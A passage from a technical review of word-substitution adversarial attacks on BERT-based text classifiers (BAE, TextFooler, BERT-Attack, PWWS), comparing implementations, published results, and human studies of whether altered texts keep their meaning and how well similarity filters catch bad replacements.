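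Some of BERT's predictions for a gap are only pieces of words. In emails quoted in TextAttack's recipe for BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan told the library's developers that they kept only whole words, which they checked against the vocabulary of a set of word vectors. TextAttack's code instead strips the marks that identify a piece and treats what is left as a word. This is probably why BAE changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the liest movies" in an IMDB review in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who used TextAttack.

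### Masking the altered text

BAE-R draws candidates using the text as it stands after any earlier replacements, unlike the published version of BERT-Attack. Once "beer" has replaced "coffee" in "He drinks strong coffee every morning", "cold" can become a candidate for "strong".

The new words are therefore more likely to fit together, but one bad replacement can lead to another. If "awful" replaced "great" in the restaurant review, BERT would fill the gap in "Our server was awful and we had ___ service", and its top predictions would probably include "terrible" and "poor". The review would still read fluently, but its meaning would be even further from what the customer wrote.

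Masking each word in turn also takes the extra computation that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid. It doesn't add queries to the victim classifier, because the attacker runs its own copy of BERT.

OpenAttack's version of BAE masks the original sentence every time, so it loses the advantage of masking afresh. It also numbers positions by whole words but applies the mask to a list of word pieces. If BERT splits an earlier word into several pieces, the code masks the wrong token, and BERT predicts candidates for a different place in the sentence.

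### The filters

Only the filters and the final choice tie a candidate to the original meaning. BAE-R has four filters:

- **Part of speech.** The candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word.
- **Stop words.** The candidate can't be a very common word such as "the".
- **Antonyms.** In sentiment tasks, counter-fitted vectors help identify opposites of the original word.
- **Sentence similarity.** The changed text must have a USE similarity of at least 0.8.

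BAE's similarity filter is stricter than its threshold of 0.8 suggests. Garg and Ramakrishnan built BAE on TextFooler's code, and according to TextAttack's recipe, it also omits the division by π from the similarity calculation. The threshold therefore allows an angle of only 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, between the two sentence vectors, which is equivalent to a cosine of 0.98. A cosine of 0.8 would allow 37 degrees, and TextFooler allows about 29 degrees.

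However, this strict limit applies only to texts long enough to fill the filter's 15-word window. For shorter texts, Garg and Ramakrishnan set the threshold to 0.1, which they say "translates roughly to almost always accepting the new text". Their Yelp sentences average 12 words and their Amazon product reviews average 10, so the filter probably had little effect on most of them. In longer texts, BAE compares each new version with the one just before it, so the text can drift from the original in small steps, as it can in TextFooler.

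"The food was good" has only four words, so the looser rule applies. "Bad" is an adjective like "good" and isn't a stop word, so only the antonym filter is likely to remove it. Even a perfect antonym filter would allow "The food was cold", which is also a complaint.

TextAttack's version has no antonym filter and skips the similarity check for texts of fewer than 15 words, so it could change "good" to "bad" here. It would also have skipped the check for the list of emotions above, which has 11 words.

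For longer texts, the library always compares the new version with the original, which prevents gradual drift. But the developers seem to have confused two scales. They converted the threshold to 0.936 on a scale based on the angle between the vectors, then applied that number to the cosine, which makes the limit about 21 degrees instead of 11.

The library's version of BAE, like its version of TextFooler, lets nouns and verbs replace each other. In one news item that Singh and colleagues attacked, BAE changed "Congress Passes Bill" to "Congress senate Bill".

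### Inserting words

The other three versions of BAE insert words. They add a blank marker to the left or right of an important word, and BERT fills in the blank. The table shows what TextFooler and each version, or mode, of BAE did to the review "This film offers many delights and surprises". All five attacks changed BERT's label from positive to negative.

| Attack | Change at each position | Result |
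|---|---|---|
| BAE-R | Replace the word | This movie offers enough delights and surprises |
| BAE-I | Insert a word beside it | This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises |
| BAE-R/I | Replace or insert | This lovely film serves several pleasure and surprises |
| BAE-R+I | Replace, then insert | This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises |
| TextFooler | Replace the word | This flick citations disparate revel and surprises |

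BAE-I changed the label while keeping every word of the review. Classifiers process words in combination, so an inserted word can change how much its neighbours affect the label. In BERT, the vector for each word depends on all the others. The convolutional network that Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked processes text in windows of three to five words, and an extra word can split up a phrase the network relied on.

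The BAE-I result is also a clear error by the classifier. "Lovely" and "pleasant" add praise, so no reader would think the review had become negative. When BAE replaces words instead, it is often harder to be sure that the classifier is wrong. "Enough delights" is fainter praise than "many delights", and "decent" is fainter than "great", although both reviews remain favourable.

But an insertion can change the text's meaning even though all the original words remain. Inserting "hardly" before "good" in "The food was good" would reverse the judgement. The stop-word filter blocks "not" but probably allows "hardly", and an inserted word can't be required to match the original word's part of speech because it doesn't replace one.

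Garg and Ramakrishnan tested how much it helps to allow both replacement and insertion. On 24.3% of MR test sentences, the replace-or-insert mode succeeded against BERT where replacement alone had failed. On 12.9%, it succeeded where insertion alone had failed. These figures include the 5.7% of sentences on which each operation alone had failed. Insertion therefore added more successes than replacement did.

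Allowing insertions as well as replacements occasionally made the attack fail. BERT's accuracy on MR was 23.7 points lower under BAE-R/I than under BAE-R, slightly less than the 24.3% just mentioned, because BAE-R succeeded on about 0.6% of sentences for which BAE-R/I failed. This can happen when a greedy search makes the insertion that looks best at that step and then never finds the pair of replacements that would have worked.

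Later tests of "BAE" often leave out insertion, because TextAttack's standard recipe contains only BAE-R. OpenAttack offers all four modes, but its version of BAE-R/I chooses at random between replacing and inserting at each position, instead of comparing the best replacement with the best insertion.

### The original results

In 2020, Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked BERT classifiers on seven datasets. Four contain reviews, and the other three are MPQA (short phrases that express positive or negative opinions), Subj (subjective or objective sentences) and TREC (questions sorted by the type of answer they need). The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

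| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Yelp | 95.0 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | 85.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 16.0 |
| MR | 85.3 | 30.7 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| MPQA | 90.7 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Subj | 97.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
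| TREC | 97.6 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |

BAE-R was weaker than TextFooler on every dataset except TREC. The gap was only four sentences out of 100 on Yelp, but about 140 out of 1,067 on MR. The two modes that combine replacement with insertion beat TextFooler on all seven datasets. They also had more options to try at each position, and Garg and Ramakrishnan don't report how many queries any of the attacks used.

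TextFooler did much worse here than in its own paper, where it reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5%. Its altered texts were also much closer to the originals, with an average USE similarity of 0.90 instead of 0.65. Garg and Ramakrishnan probably ran it with BAE's stricter threshold. That makes the comparison fairer, but the figures don't apply to TextFooler as Jin and colleagues released it.

Against the two older networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network, BAE-R did better than TextFooler in 13 of 14 tests. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BAE-R is at a disadvantage against BERT because the language model that proposes the words and the classifier under attack started with the same weights. Words to which the language model gives a high probability may therefore not change the classifier's internal representation much. They didn't test this, for example by taking the candidates from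 a different language model.

The reversal may reflect TextFooler's weakness against the two older networks as much as BAE-R's weakness against BERT. The older networks took counter-fitted vectors as input, and TextFooler picks replacements whose counter-fitted vectors are close to the original word's. Its replacements therefore changed those networks' input only slightly, which would have put TextFooler at a disadvantage. Consistent with this, TextFooler left BERT with a lower accuracy than either of the older networks on Amazon, Yelp and MPQA.

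Insertion also let BAE succeed with fewer changes. On TREC, Garg and Ramakrishnan varied the share of words that each attack could change, counting insertions as changes. The classifiers were fairly robust up to about 20%, and the attacks stopped improving at 40% to 50%. TREC questions average fewer than eight words, so half of a question is only three or four words.

BAE-R has remained weak in some later tests. Singh and colleagues found that a BERT classifier still labelled 81.6% of AG's News items correctly after the attack.

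### What people thought of the altered texts

In the restaurant review, TextFooler produced "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services". Individually, "tremendous" and "faultless" are arguably closer to "great" and "perfect" than BAE-R's "decent" and "outstanding". But "we assumed faultless services" is unnatural English, while BAE-R's version could pass for a real review. TextFooler's version of the film example is also unnatural, because it uses the noun "citations" where the sentence needs a verb.

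Garg and Ramakrishnan tested this difference with three annotators. For each of three datasets, they mixed 100 original texts with their successful altered versions. The annotators first read 50 other originals to learn what normal examples looked like. They then judged the sentiment of each text in the mixed set and rated its naturalness from 1 (certainly altered) to 5 (certainly original). The table gives sentiment results for all three datasets and naturalness for two of them.

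| Texts | Correct sentiment | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.7%, 90.3%, 93.3% | 4.26, 4.35 |
| BAE-R | 85.2%, 84.3%, 84.6% | 3.91, 3.89 |
| BAE-R+I | 83.8%, 79.3%, 82.4% | 3.71, 3.76 |
| TextFooler | 79.1%, 83.1%, 82.0% | 3.17, 3.41 |

The naturalness results are good evidence that BAE-R's texts were harder to spot. BAE-R led TextFooler by 0.74 points on one dataset and 0.48 on the other, which are large gaps on a five-point scale. Part of the lead may come from the choice of texts, because the annotators saw only successful attacks and TextFooler usually succeeded on more texts against BERT. Some of those extra texts were probably harder to attack and needed more changes, which would have lowered TextFooler's average naturalness score.

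The sentiment results are less clear. BAE-R led by six points on one dataset but by less than three on the other two, and with at most 100 altered texts per attack, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Mozes and colleagues later found the opposite order. People recognised the original sentiment in 93% of TextFooler's successful texts and 82% of BAE-R's.

Neither question covered whether the altered text kept its meaning. A change from "great" to "decent" would get full marks for sentiment and might get them for naturalness too. For meaning, the paper relies on USE scores, and it reports that every version of BAE had a higher average than TextFooler. But against BERT, BAE-R's average was lower than TextFooler's on five of the seven datasets, including MR, where it was 0.87 compared with 0.90.

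The USE scores also differ from the annotators' ratings on insertion. Against BERT, BAE-R+I had a higher average similarity than BAE-R on all seven datasets (0.92 compared with 0.87 on MR), yet people found its texts less natural and recognised the original sentiment less often. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as a sign that USE is a poor measure of whether a text has kept its meaning. Insertion probably scores higher because it leaves more of the original text in place, which keeps the two sentence vectors close even when the new word is odd, like "platform" in "film platform".

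## Do words that fit the sentence also keep its meaning?

BERT-Attack and BAE assume that a word BERT predicts for a position will fit the sentence, but such a word may mean something quite different from the word it replaces. Chiang and Lee tested this on the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News items. For each word, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources, before applying any sentence filter, and looked them up in WordNet. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind.

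| Source of the 30 candidates | Matched-sense synonyms | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors (TextFooler) | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word visible (BERT-Attack) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |
| BERT, word hidden (BAE) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |

(As before, the attack names in the table correct Chiang and Lee's swap of the two BERT-based methods.)

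Counter-fitted vectors gave the most synonyms, and predicting a hidden word gave the fewest. But even the vectors gave a synonym that matched the word's sense in the sentence for at most about one in five attacked words.

Only the sets of replacement words from BERT contained antonyms, because counter-fitting pushes known antonyms apart in the embedding space. Antonyms were nearly as common as synonyms with the right sense when the original word was hidden from BERT. BERT proposed more of both when the word was left visible.

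WordNet is a strict test, though, because a usable replacement doesn't have to be a listed synonym. One of the news items begins "The Race is On", where "on" means "under way". The counter-fitted list has words related to the preposition, such as "pertaining", "toward" and "circa", and TextFooler ended up with "The Race is Around". Both BERT lists include "ongoing", which has the right meaning, and "over", which reverses it, but WordNet probably doesn't list the first as a synonym of "on" or the second as an antonym. The last column of the table therefore mixes good candidates with bad ones. Chiang and Lee consider most of these candidates unrelated to the original word, but acknowledge that they didn't have people rate them.

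They also sorted the replacement words that finished attacks had used in AG's News items to fool BERT. Matched-sense synonyms made up 0.8% of TextFooler's replacements and 0.9% of BAE's, so the difference between the two on this measure disappears once each attack has filtered and chosen among its candidates. The share was about a fifth for PWWS, but the test favours that attack because it takes its words from WordNet.

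The finished attacks differ much more in how many words they changed. One item reports that unions at the firm Turner Newall are disappointed after talks with its "stricken parent firm". BAE changed only two words, turning "T N pension" into "T pl pension" and "Turner Newall" into "Turner network". TextFooler changed ten, turning "stricken parent firm" into "bereaved parenting corporations". BAE's two words are no closer in meaning to the originals than TextFooler's ten, but readers can still follow BAE's version. A study of single replacements may therefore rank the attacks differently from a study of whole texts.

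### Ratings of single replacements

Hauser and colleagues asked paid online workers to judge single replacements. They ran TextAttack's versions of four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG's News and Yelp, and took 100 replacements from each attack. Five workers saw each replacement highlighted in an 11-word window and rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). For another 100 replacements per attack, ten workers saw only the original word and its replacement.

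| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Share rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A score of 4 is neutral, so on average the workers disagreed that any of the four attacks preserved meaning. TextFooler did much better than both BERT-based attacks.

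Showing raters the sentence changed their ratings in ways that fit what we know about the candidate sets. Ratings for the two BERT-based attacks rose slightly, but the rises are small enough to be due to chance and too small to make up for how far the replacements were in meaning from the original words. Ratings for PWWS fell by more than a point, probably because many of its synonyms match the wrong sense of the original word. TextFooler's ratings fell less, perhaps because its filters check each neighbour against the sentence.

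The workers found it hard to separate fit from meaning. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning of a sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added a note that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the same context. They also planted test pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers. The note may have made the workers stricter, but without it the study would partly have measured how well the words fit.

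An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how many successful attacks preserve the meaning throughout. They call a replacement valid if its average rating reaches a threshold, and an attack valid if all its replacements are valid. Let v be the share of valid replacements and p(i) the share of successful attacks that changed exactly i words. Then

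P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) · vⁱ

With a threshold of 5 ("somewhat agree"), a text in which TextFooler changed one word has about a 24% chance of being valid (v ≈ 0.24). The chance falls to 5.8% with two changes and to less than 0.1% with five. When TextFooler attacked the training sets, only 11% of its altered AG's News items and 26% of its altered Yelp reviews had just one or two words changed, and nearly all the valid attacks must come from that group. The estimated share of attacks that are valid is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

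Raising v to the power of i assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not independent, but expect the estimates to be, if anything, too high. One reason is that people are probably less willing to accept a text with several changes, even if each is acceptable by itself.

The estimates could also be too low. If all of TextFooler's valid replacements were in half of its texts, v would be 0.48 in those texts and zero in the rest. A text with two changes would then have an 11.5% chance of being valid, twice the estimate under independence. The figures of 1% to 4% are therefore rough. They also apply only to semantic preservation, and a text with one poor replacement may well keep its original label.

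### Ratings of whole texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks, again in TextAttack's versions. The attacks targeted sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and used texts of at most 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. Participants first saw a mix of altered and unaltered texts, one at a time. They labeled each text's sentiment, rated its clarity from 1 to 4 and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they compared other altered texts with their originals, and judged whether the changes had added grammatical errors and how well they preserved the meaning.

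| Texts | Original label kept | Suspected of alteration | Errors added | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | 3.44 | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 2.64 | 1.70 |

BAE's texts kept their label only slightly more than 50% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing between two labels. With about 200 ratings per attack, the 30-point gap between BAE and TextFooler is too large to be due to chance. People also rated BAE lowest for keeping the original meaning, which matches the ratings of single replacements.

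BAE did best of the four on fluency. People found its texts suspicious least often, though they still suspected half of them, and they reported added errors much less often than for the other three. Its clarity score was no better than TextFooler's.

Another result suggests that replacements from a language model are harder to spot. People who suspected a text marked the words they thought had changed. They found 30% of BERT-Attack's replacements and 35% of BAE's, compared with 45% of TextFooler's and 50% of PWWS's. But people suspected BERT-Attack's texts slightly more often than TextFooler's, and more than half of BERT-Attack's texts had new errors. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack has no part-of-speech check, unlike its versions of TextFooler and BAE, which may explain the errors.

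CLARE, another attack in the survey, also fills masked positions with a language model's predictions, and it shows the same trade-off as BAE. People judged that it added errors to 16.4% of texts, the lowest figure of all nine attacks, and gave it the second-highest clarity score, 2.88. But only 55.4% of its texts kept their label, and its meaning score was 1.7, the same as BAE's.

(The paper also reports how many texts contained errors when people saw them without the original, and finds, oddly, that texts with errors aroused less suspicion. These figures are probably reversed. The form asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. Read that way, BERT-Attack has the least grammatical texts and CLARE the most, which agrees with the figures for added errors.)

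Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their sample across different shares of changed words, up to 40%, so the survey doesn't represent typical attacks. Among the texts that people rated for sentiment, more than a fifth of the words had changed in about two-thirds of BAE's and about three-quarters of TextFooler's. In ordinary use, BAE changes far fewer words. The sampling makes the comparison between these two attacks fairer, since neither gains much by changing fewer words. A faster version of the genetic attack scored highest for clarity (3.06) and meaning (2.67), but its 20% limit on changed words probably helped.

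More recent evidence also suggests that masked predictions often change the meaning. Fazla and colleagues describe an evaluation of their own attack, which replaces words with a masked language model's predictions and sometimes deletes words. People judged that only 7% of the altered texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues suggest that the predictions suited the context but that nothing tied them to the original word, so some were antonyms. They blame the deletions for much of the nonsense. Nearly all the texts came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist altered texts, so the attack probably had to make more drastic changes than usual.

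### How common the inserted words are

Hauser and colleagues counted how often each replacement word occurs in the training data, which gives some further evidence about fluency. The table shows the medians.

| Attack | AG's News, original words | AG's News, replacements | Yelp, original words | Yelp, replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
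| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

BERT-Attack mostly replaces common words with other common words, which may be why people found so few of the replacements. TextFooler and PWWS introduce words that are rare in a classifier's training data and that reviewers and journalists rarely use. BAE's figures are surprisingly low for words predicted by a language model. Stray word pieces such as "liest" probably lower the median.

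Many of the replacements were also more typical of another label. On AG's News, only 9% of BAE's replacements occurred at a higher rate in the item's true topic than in any other, compared with 53% of the words they replaced. With four topics, the figure for words chosen at random would be about 25%, which is roughly the figure for TextFooler's replacements. "Turner network" is probably an example of a replacement from another topic, since "network" is more typical of technology news than of an item about pensions. Words from any topic can fit next to a company name, and the attack picks whichever one misleads the classifier most.

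### When the rest of the text preserves the label

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues compared attacks on RoBERTa using full IMDB reviews. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text. In their comparison, 82% of the BAE texts that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment, compared with 55.4% in the survey.

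A long review gives readers many clues to its sentiment, so they can still recognise it when a replacement changes the meaning of one phrase. In a negative review that called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". RoBERTa then labelled the review positive, but people gave it the most negative sentiment rating possible. The replacement nearly reverses the meaning of the phrase, yet the attack counts as label-preserving because the rest of the review is so hostile.

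Mozes and colleagues also tested whether people could choose better words than the algorithms. They asked 43 online workers to fool RoBERTa by replacing single words in 170 reviews while preserving meaning and grammar. The workers saw which words mattered most to the classifier and how its score changed after each round of replacements.

The workers fooled RoBERTa on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler and 43.0% for BAE. But other people recognised the original sentiment in only 58% of the workers' successful texts, a smaller share than for any of the algorithms. The workers may have favoured words that shifted the sentiment because those words also changed the score they were watching. In the review above, "dullest" became "simplest", which removes much of the criticism. Words that fit the sentence evidently don't always preserve its label, even when a person who understands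 the sentence chooses them freely.

The differences in naturalness were small, and none of these attacks differed significantly from the others. Among successful texts that kept their sentiment, the average naturalness rating fell by 0.20 points out of 5 for BAE, 0.50 for the human-written texts and 0.67 for TextFooler. BAE also had the advantage of changing fewer words, 4.0% compared with 8.4% for TextFooler.

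LanguageTool, a program that detects spelling and grammar mistakes, found more errors in 92.4% of BAE's texts than in the originals, compared with 56.5% of TextFooler's and 34.7% of the human-written ones. In the survey, by contrast, people said that BAE added errors to only 29.0% of texts. The program counts misspellings, so word pieces like "liest" probably explain some of the difference. A full review also has room for more changes than a 50-word text, and one extra error was enough for a text to count. People's judgements are better evidence of how a text reads than the program's error counts.

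Length makes a similar difference in *LBA* (2026), which introduces a hard-label attack and compares it with four others. The language model GPT-4o relabelled altered texts that had fooled BERT. Depending on the attack, it gave 92% to 95% of the Yelp reviews their original label, but only 61% to 66% of the much shorter MR sentences. It labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly. Ten volunteers had similar results on the altered MR sentences, at 63% to 70%.

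A text that keeps its label may still read badly. GPT-4o also reported fully understanding only 16% to 32% of the Yelp texts. These attacks were limited to very few queries and no scores, so the figures are not estimates for TextFooler, BERT-Attack or BAE. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) compared TextFooler and BAE with a new attack based on a large language model. GPT-4 also agreed with human judges there, and both chose the new attack's text as the most natural in more than half of the cases.

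Whether a substitution preserves the meaning that matters depends on the task as well as the length of the text. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports a test in which the classifier decides whether two questions have the same meaning. People correctly labelled only 71.5% of the pairs that TextFooler had altered. In one pair, TextFooler had changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". The adjectives are related, but only "mechanical engineer" names a profession. Such a change would hardly affect the sentiment of a long review, but it can determine whether two questions match.

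### Validation for a benchmark

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) checked labels on a larger scale in *Adversarial GLUE*. They built a benchmark by running existing attacks on sentiment, entailment and question-matching tasks and keeping only the texts that people still labelled correctly. They reported rejecting about 90% of the texts and concluded that most attacks tend to produce invalid or ambiguous examples.

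That conclusion is too strong, because automatic checks removed most of the texts before anyone read them. The first check discarded every text that fooled one classifier but not two others, and the second discarded every text with more than 15% of its words changed. On film-review sentences, the two checks together removed 75% of TextFooler's texts and 79% of BERT-Attack's. A text that fails to fool a second classifier may still be valid.

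Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining text. A text stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them gave it its original label. Readers can use the published rejection rates to calculate what share of the texts passed this stage.

| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 37% | 48% |
| Question pairs (QQP) | 29% | 17% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 22% | 20% |
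| Entailment (RTE) | 43% | 32% |
| Question and possible answer (QNLI) | 25% | 24% |

Some unaltered texts would also fail such a strict test. On MultiNLI, the trained annotators labelled 80.4% of unaltered pairs correctly on average. If their mistakes were independent, at least four out of five would give the correct label for only about three-quarters of these pairs. But at most about a quarter of the altered MultiNLI pairs from either attack passed, so many had probably lost a clear label.

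TextFooler's lead over BERT-Attack disappears on film reviews and is small on two of the other tasks. Wang and colleagues required each replacement word to have a minimum cosine similarity to the original word. For TextFooler, the minimum was 0.8 in sentiment tasks and 0.7 elsewhere. For BERT-Attack, it was 0.4, to exclude antonyms. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack does not exclude them, which may be part of the reason BERT-Attack did worse in the survey. The limit of 15% on changed words probably helped both attacks.

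Examples could pass the human stage with bad grammar or a changed meaning. In one accepted review, BERT-Attack changed "far less funny than the original" to "far smaller funny than the original". The reviewer's disappointment is still clear, but the phrase is ungrammatical. In an accepted MultiNLI pair, a woman flings back the left side of her "sleeve" instead of her "coat". The replacement fits the scene but changes the action. The correct label is still "neutral" because the hypothesis is about the length of her coat, which neither version gives.

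### Why BAE's own ratings were better

Garg and Ramakrishnan concluded from their own ratings that BAE's texts were more grammatical and more coherent in meaning than TextFooler's. Later studies mostly support the claim about fluency. In the survey, people suspected BAE's texts less often, had more trouble finding the changed words and reported fewer new errors. The main exception is the automatic grammar check.

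The claim about meaning has much less support. BAE's annotators never compared an altered text with its original, although Jin and colleagues had already asked people to do this for TextFooler. When two later studies asked about meaning directly, BAE came last among the four attacks in both. These results are compatible with BAE's own, because a sentence can be natural and coherent but mean something different from the original.

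The results do conflict on whether BAE's texts keep their labels. People gave the texts their original sentiment label about 85% of the time in the BAE paper, 82% in the study of full reviews and 55% in the survey. The length of the reviews can explain the 82%, but length can't explain the 85%, because the BAE paper used very short sentences.

The most likely explanation for the 85% is that TextAttack's version of BAE lacks the antonym filter. Without the filter, BAE can change "good" to "bad", which usually reverses the correct label of a short sentence. The survey's heavily altered texts may also have contributed, although Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and label preservation. Nobody seems to have tested the filter's effect by asking people to label BAE's texts with and without it.

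Differences between the victim models probably matter less, because the later studies attacked BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which are closely related. A more robust victim forces an attack to make more changes, but there is no obvious reason for this to reverse the ranking of TextFooler and BAE.

The number of judgements matters more. BAE's small lead over TextFooler in the BAE paper's own sentiment ratings could easily be due to chance, unlike TextFooler's lead in the survey.

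The ratings covered only successful attacks, which should have favoured BAE. In the tests by Hauser and colleagues, BAE succeeded on only 14% of AG's News items and 32% of Yelp reviews, while TextFooler succeeded on 85% and 90%. BAE's rated words therefore came from the texts that were easiest to attack, where mild changes are most likely to be enough. They still had the lowest ratings, so the true gap in how well the two attacks preserve meaning may be wider than the gap in their ratings.

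None of these studies varied the source of the words while keeping everything else fixed. Some of TextFooler's lead must come from its filters. PWWS and TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack are a better comparison because neither checks word-level similarity and BERT-Attack's sentence check is very loose. In context, their replacements averaged 2.70 and 2.55 out of 7. In the survey, their texts kept the original label 74.8% and 71.1% of the time and scored 2.09 and 2.07 out of 4 for meaning. An unfiltered synonym list and BERT's predictions for a visible word therefore preserve meaning about equally well, and neither does so reliably.

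## Can similarity and grammar filters remove the bad candidates?

Synonym lists and language models don't reliably propose words that keep a sentence's meaning, so the attacks rely on filters to reject unsuitable ones. These filters can also accept bad replacements or reject good ones. The main filters compare the old word with the new one, compare the two versions of the text, or check the grammar.

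### Comparing the two words

A word filter rejects a replacement if the cosine similarity between the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new words is too low. Chiang and Lee tested how well this similarity separates synonyms that match the original word's sense from other replacements. For each word that TextFooler had changed in AG's News, they used WordNet to collect synonyms, antonyms and other forms of the word. They also drew common and rare words at random from the news data.

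They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a threshold accepts 50 words, including 40 of the 80 matched-sense synonyms. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/80, or 50%. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and the area under the curve summarizes all of them. A perfect filter has an area of 1, and a random one has an area of 0.5 if the two kinds of word are equally common.

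| Matched-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is very good at rejecting antonyms, because counter-fitting pushes their vectors apart. It also rejects most unrelated words. This makes it well suited to filtering BERT's predictions, which include both.

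The word-vector similarity filter is much worse at detecting replacements that match the wrong sense of a word, because a word has the same vector in all its senses. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". "Gargantuan" is close to "great" in the sense of "very large", but the reviewer meant "very good".

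The last figure in the table is below 0.5, so other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore removes synonyms before it removes changes such as "film" to "films", which usually keep the meaning but often break the grammar.

Filtering is harder in practice than the test suggests, because the two kinds of word are not equally common. Based on Chiang and Lee's counts of TextFooler's neighbours, if a filter kept all synonyms and other forms of the original word and removed everything else, only 8% of the remaining words would be matched-sense synonyms.

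### Comparing the two texts

A sentence-similarity filter could in principle do better, because it takes the context into account. Chiang and Lee tested this by replacing one to ten of the words that TextFooler had changed in each news item, using only one kind of replacement per text, such as antonyms or random common words. They computed the USE similarity to the original over the 15 words around the latest change, the window that TextFooler and BAE use.

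Antonyms got almost the same similarity scores as synonyms, and synonyms that fit the word's sense in context scored no higher than synonyms for a different sense. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Even after ten words were replaced with random common words, average similarity was roughly 0.8 or higher.

BERT-Attack's highest similarity threshold is 0.7, so a typical news item with ten random words in it would pass. TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 and BAE's 0.936 would reject more of these texts. But the scores for different kinds of replacement overlap so much that no threshold separates the good ones from the bad.

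The 15-word window accounts for some of the high scores. The news items average 39 words, so a window contains only about four of ten scattered changes. But the scores were even higher when Chiang and Lee compared the whole texts.

### Similarity and the number of changed words

Most of the words used to compute a sentence vector stay the same during an attack. If an encoder just averaged word vectors, replacing one word in 20 would leave 95% of the average unchanged, whatever the new word was. USE does more than average word vectors, but its scores still depend heavily on how many words changed.

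In regressions by Jin and colleagues, the share of words changed accounted for at least 94% of the variation in average similarity. In the classification results, similarity falls by about 0.018 for each extra percentage point of words changed. These are averages for whole datasets, so individual texts may follow the pattern less closely. They also cover only texts whose replacements had passed TextFooler's filters, which leaves less variation in quality for the similarity score to reflect.

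A more recent test in *LBA* shows the same pattern. As the query limit rose, TextFooler changed 11.4%, 13.9% and 14.9% of the words on one dataset, and the average USE similarity was 0.885, 0.861 and 0.851. Subtracting the share of changed words from 1 gives almost the same values: 0.886, 0.861 and 0.851. In this test, the similarity score therefore added almost no information beyond the share of changed words. Such a close match is partly luck, though, and it doesn't hold for the results of Jin and colleagues.

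### Fooling the encoder itself

When an altered text changes the classifier's label and passes the similarity filter, either the classifier or the filter may have made the mistake. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) calls texts that fool the filter "second-order". In one example, the premise describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the hypothesis is "Two men are sitting down". The altered hypothesis is "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, but an attack that relied on USE as its similarity filter would count this as a success.

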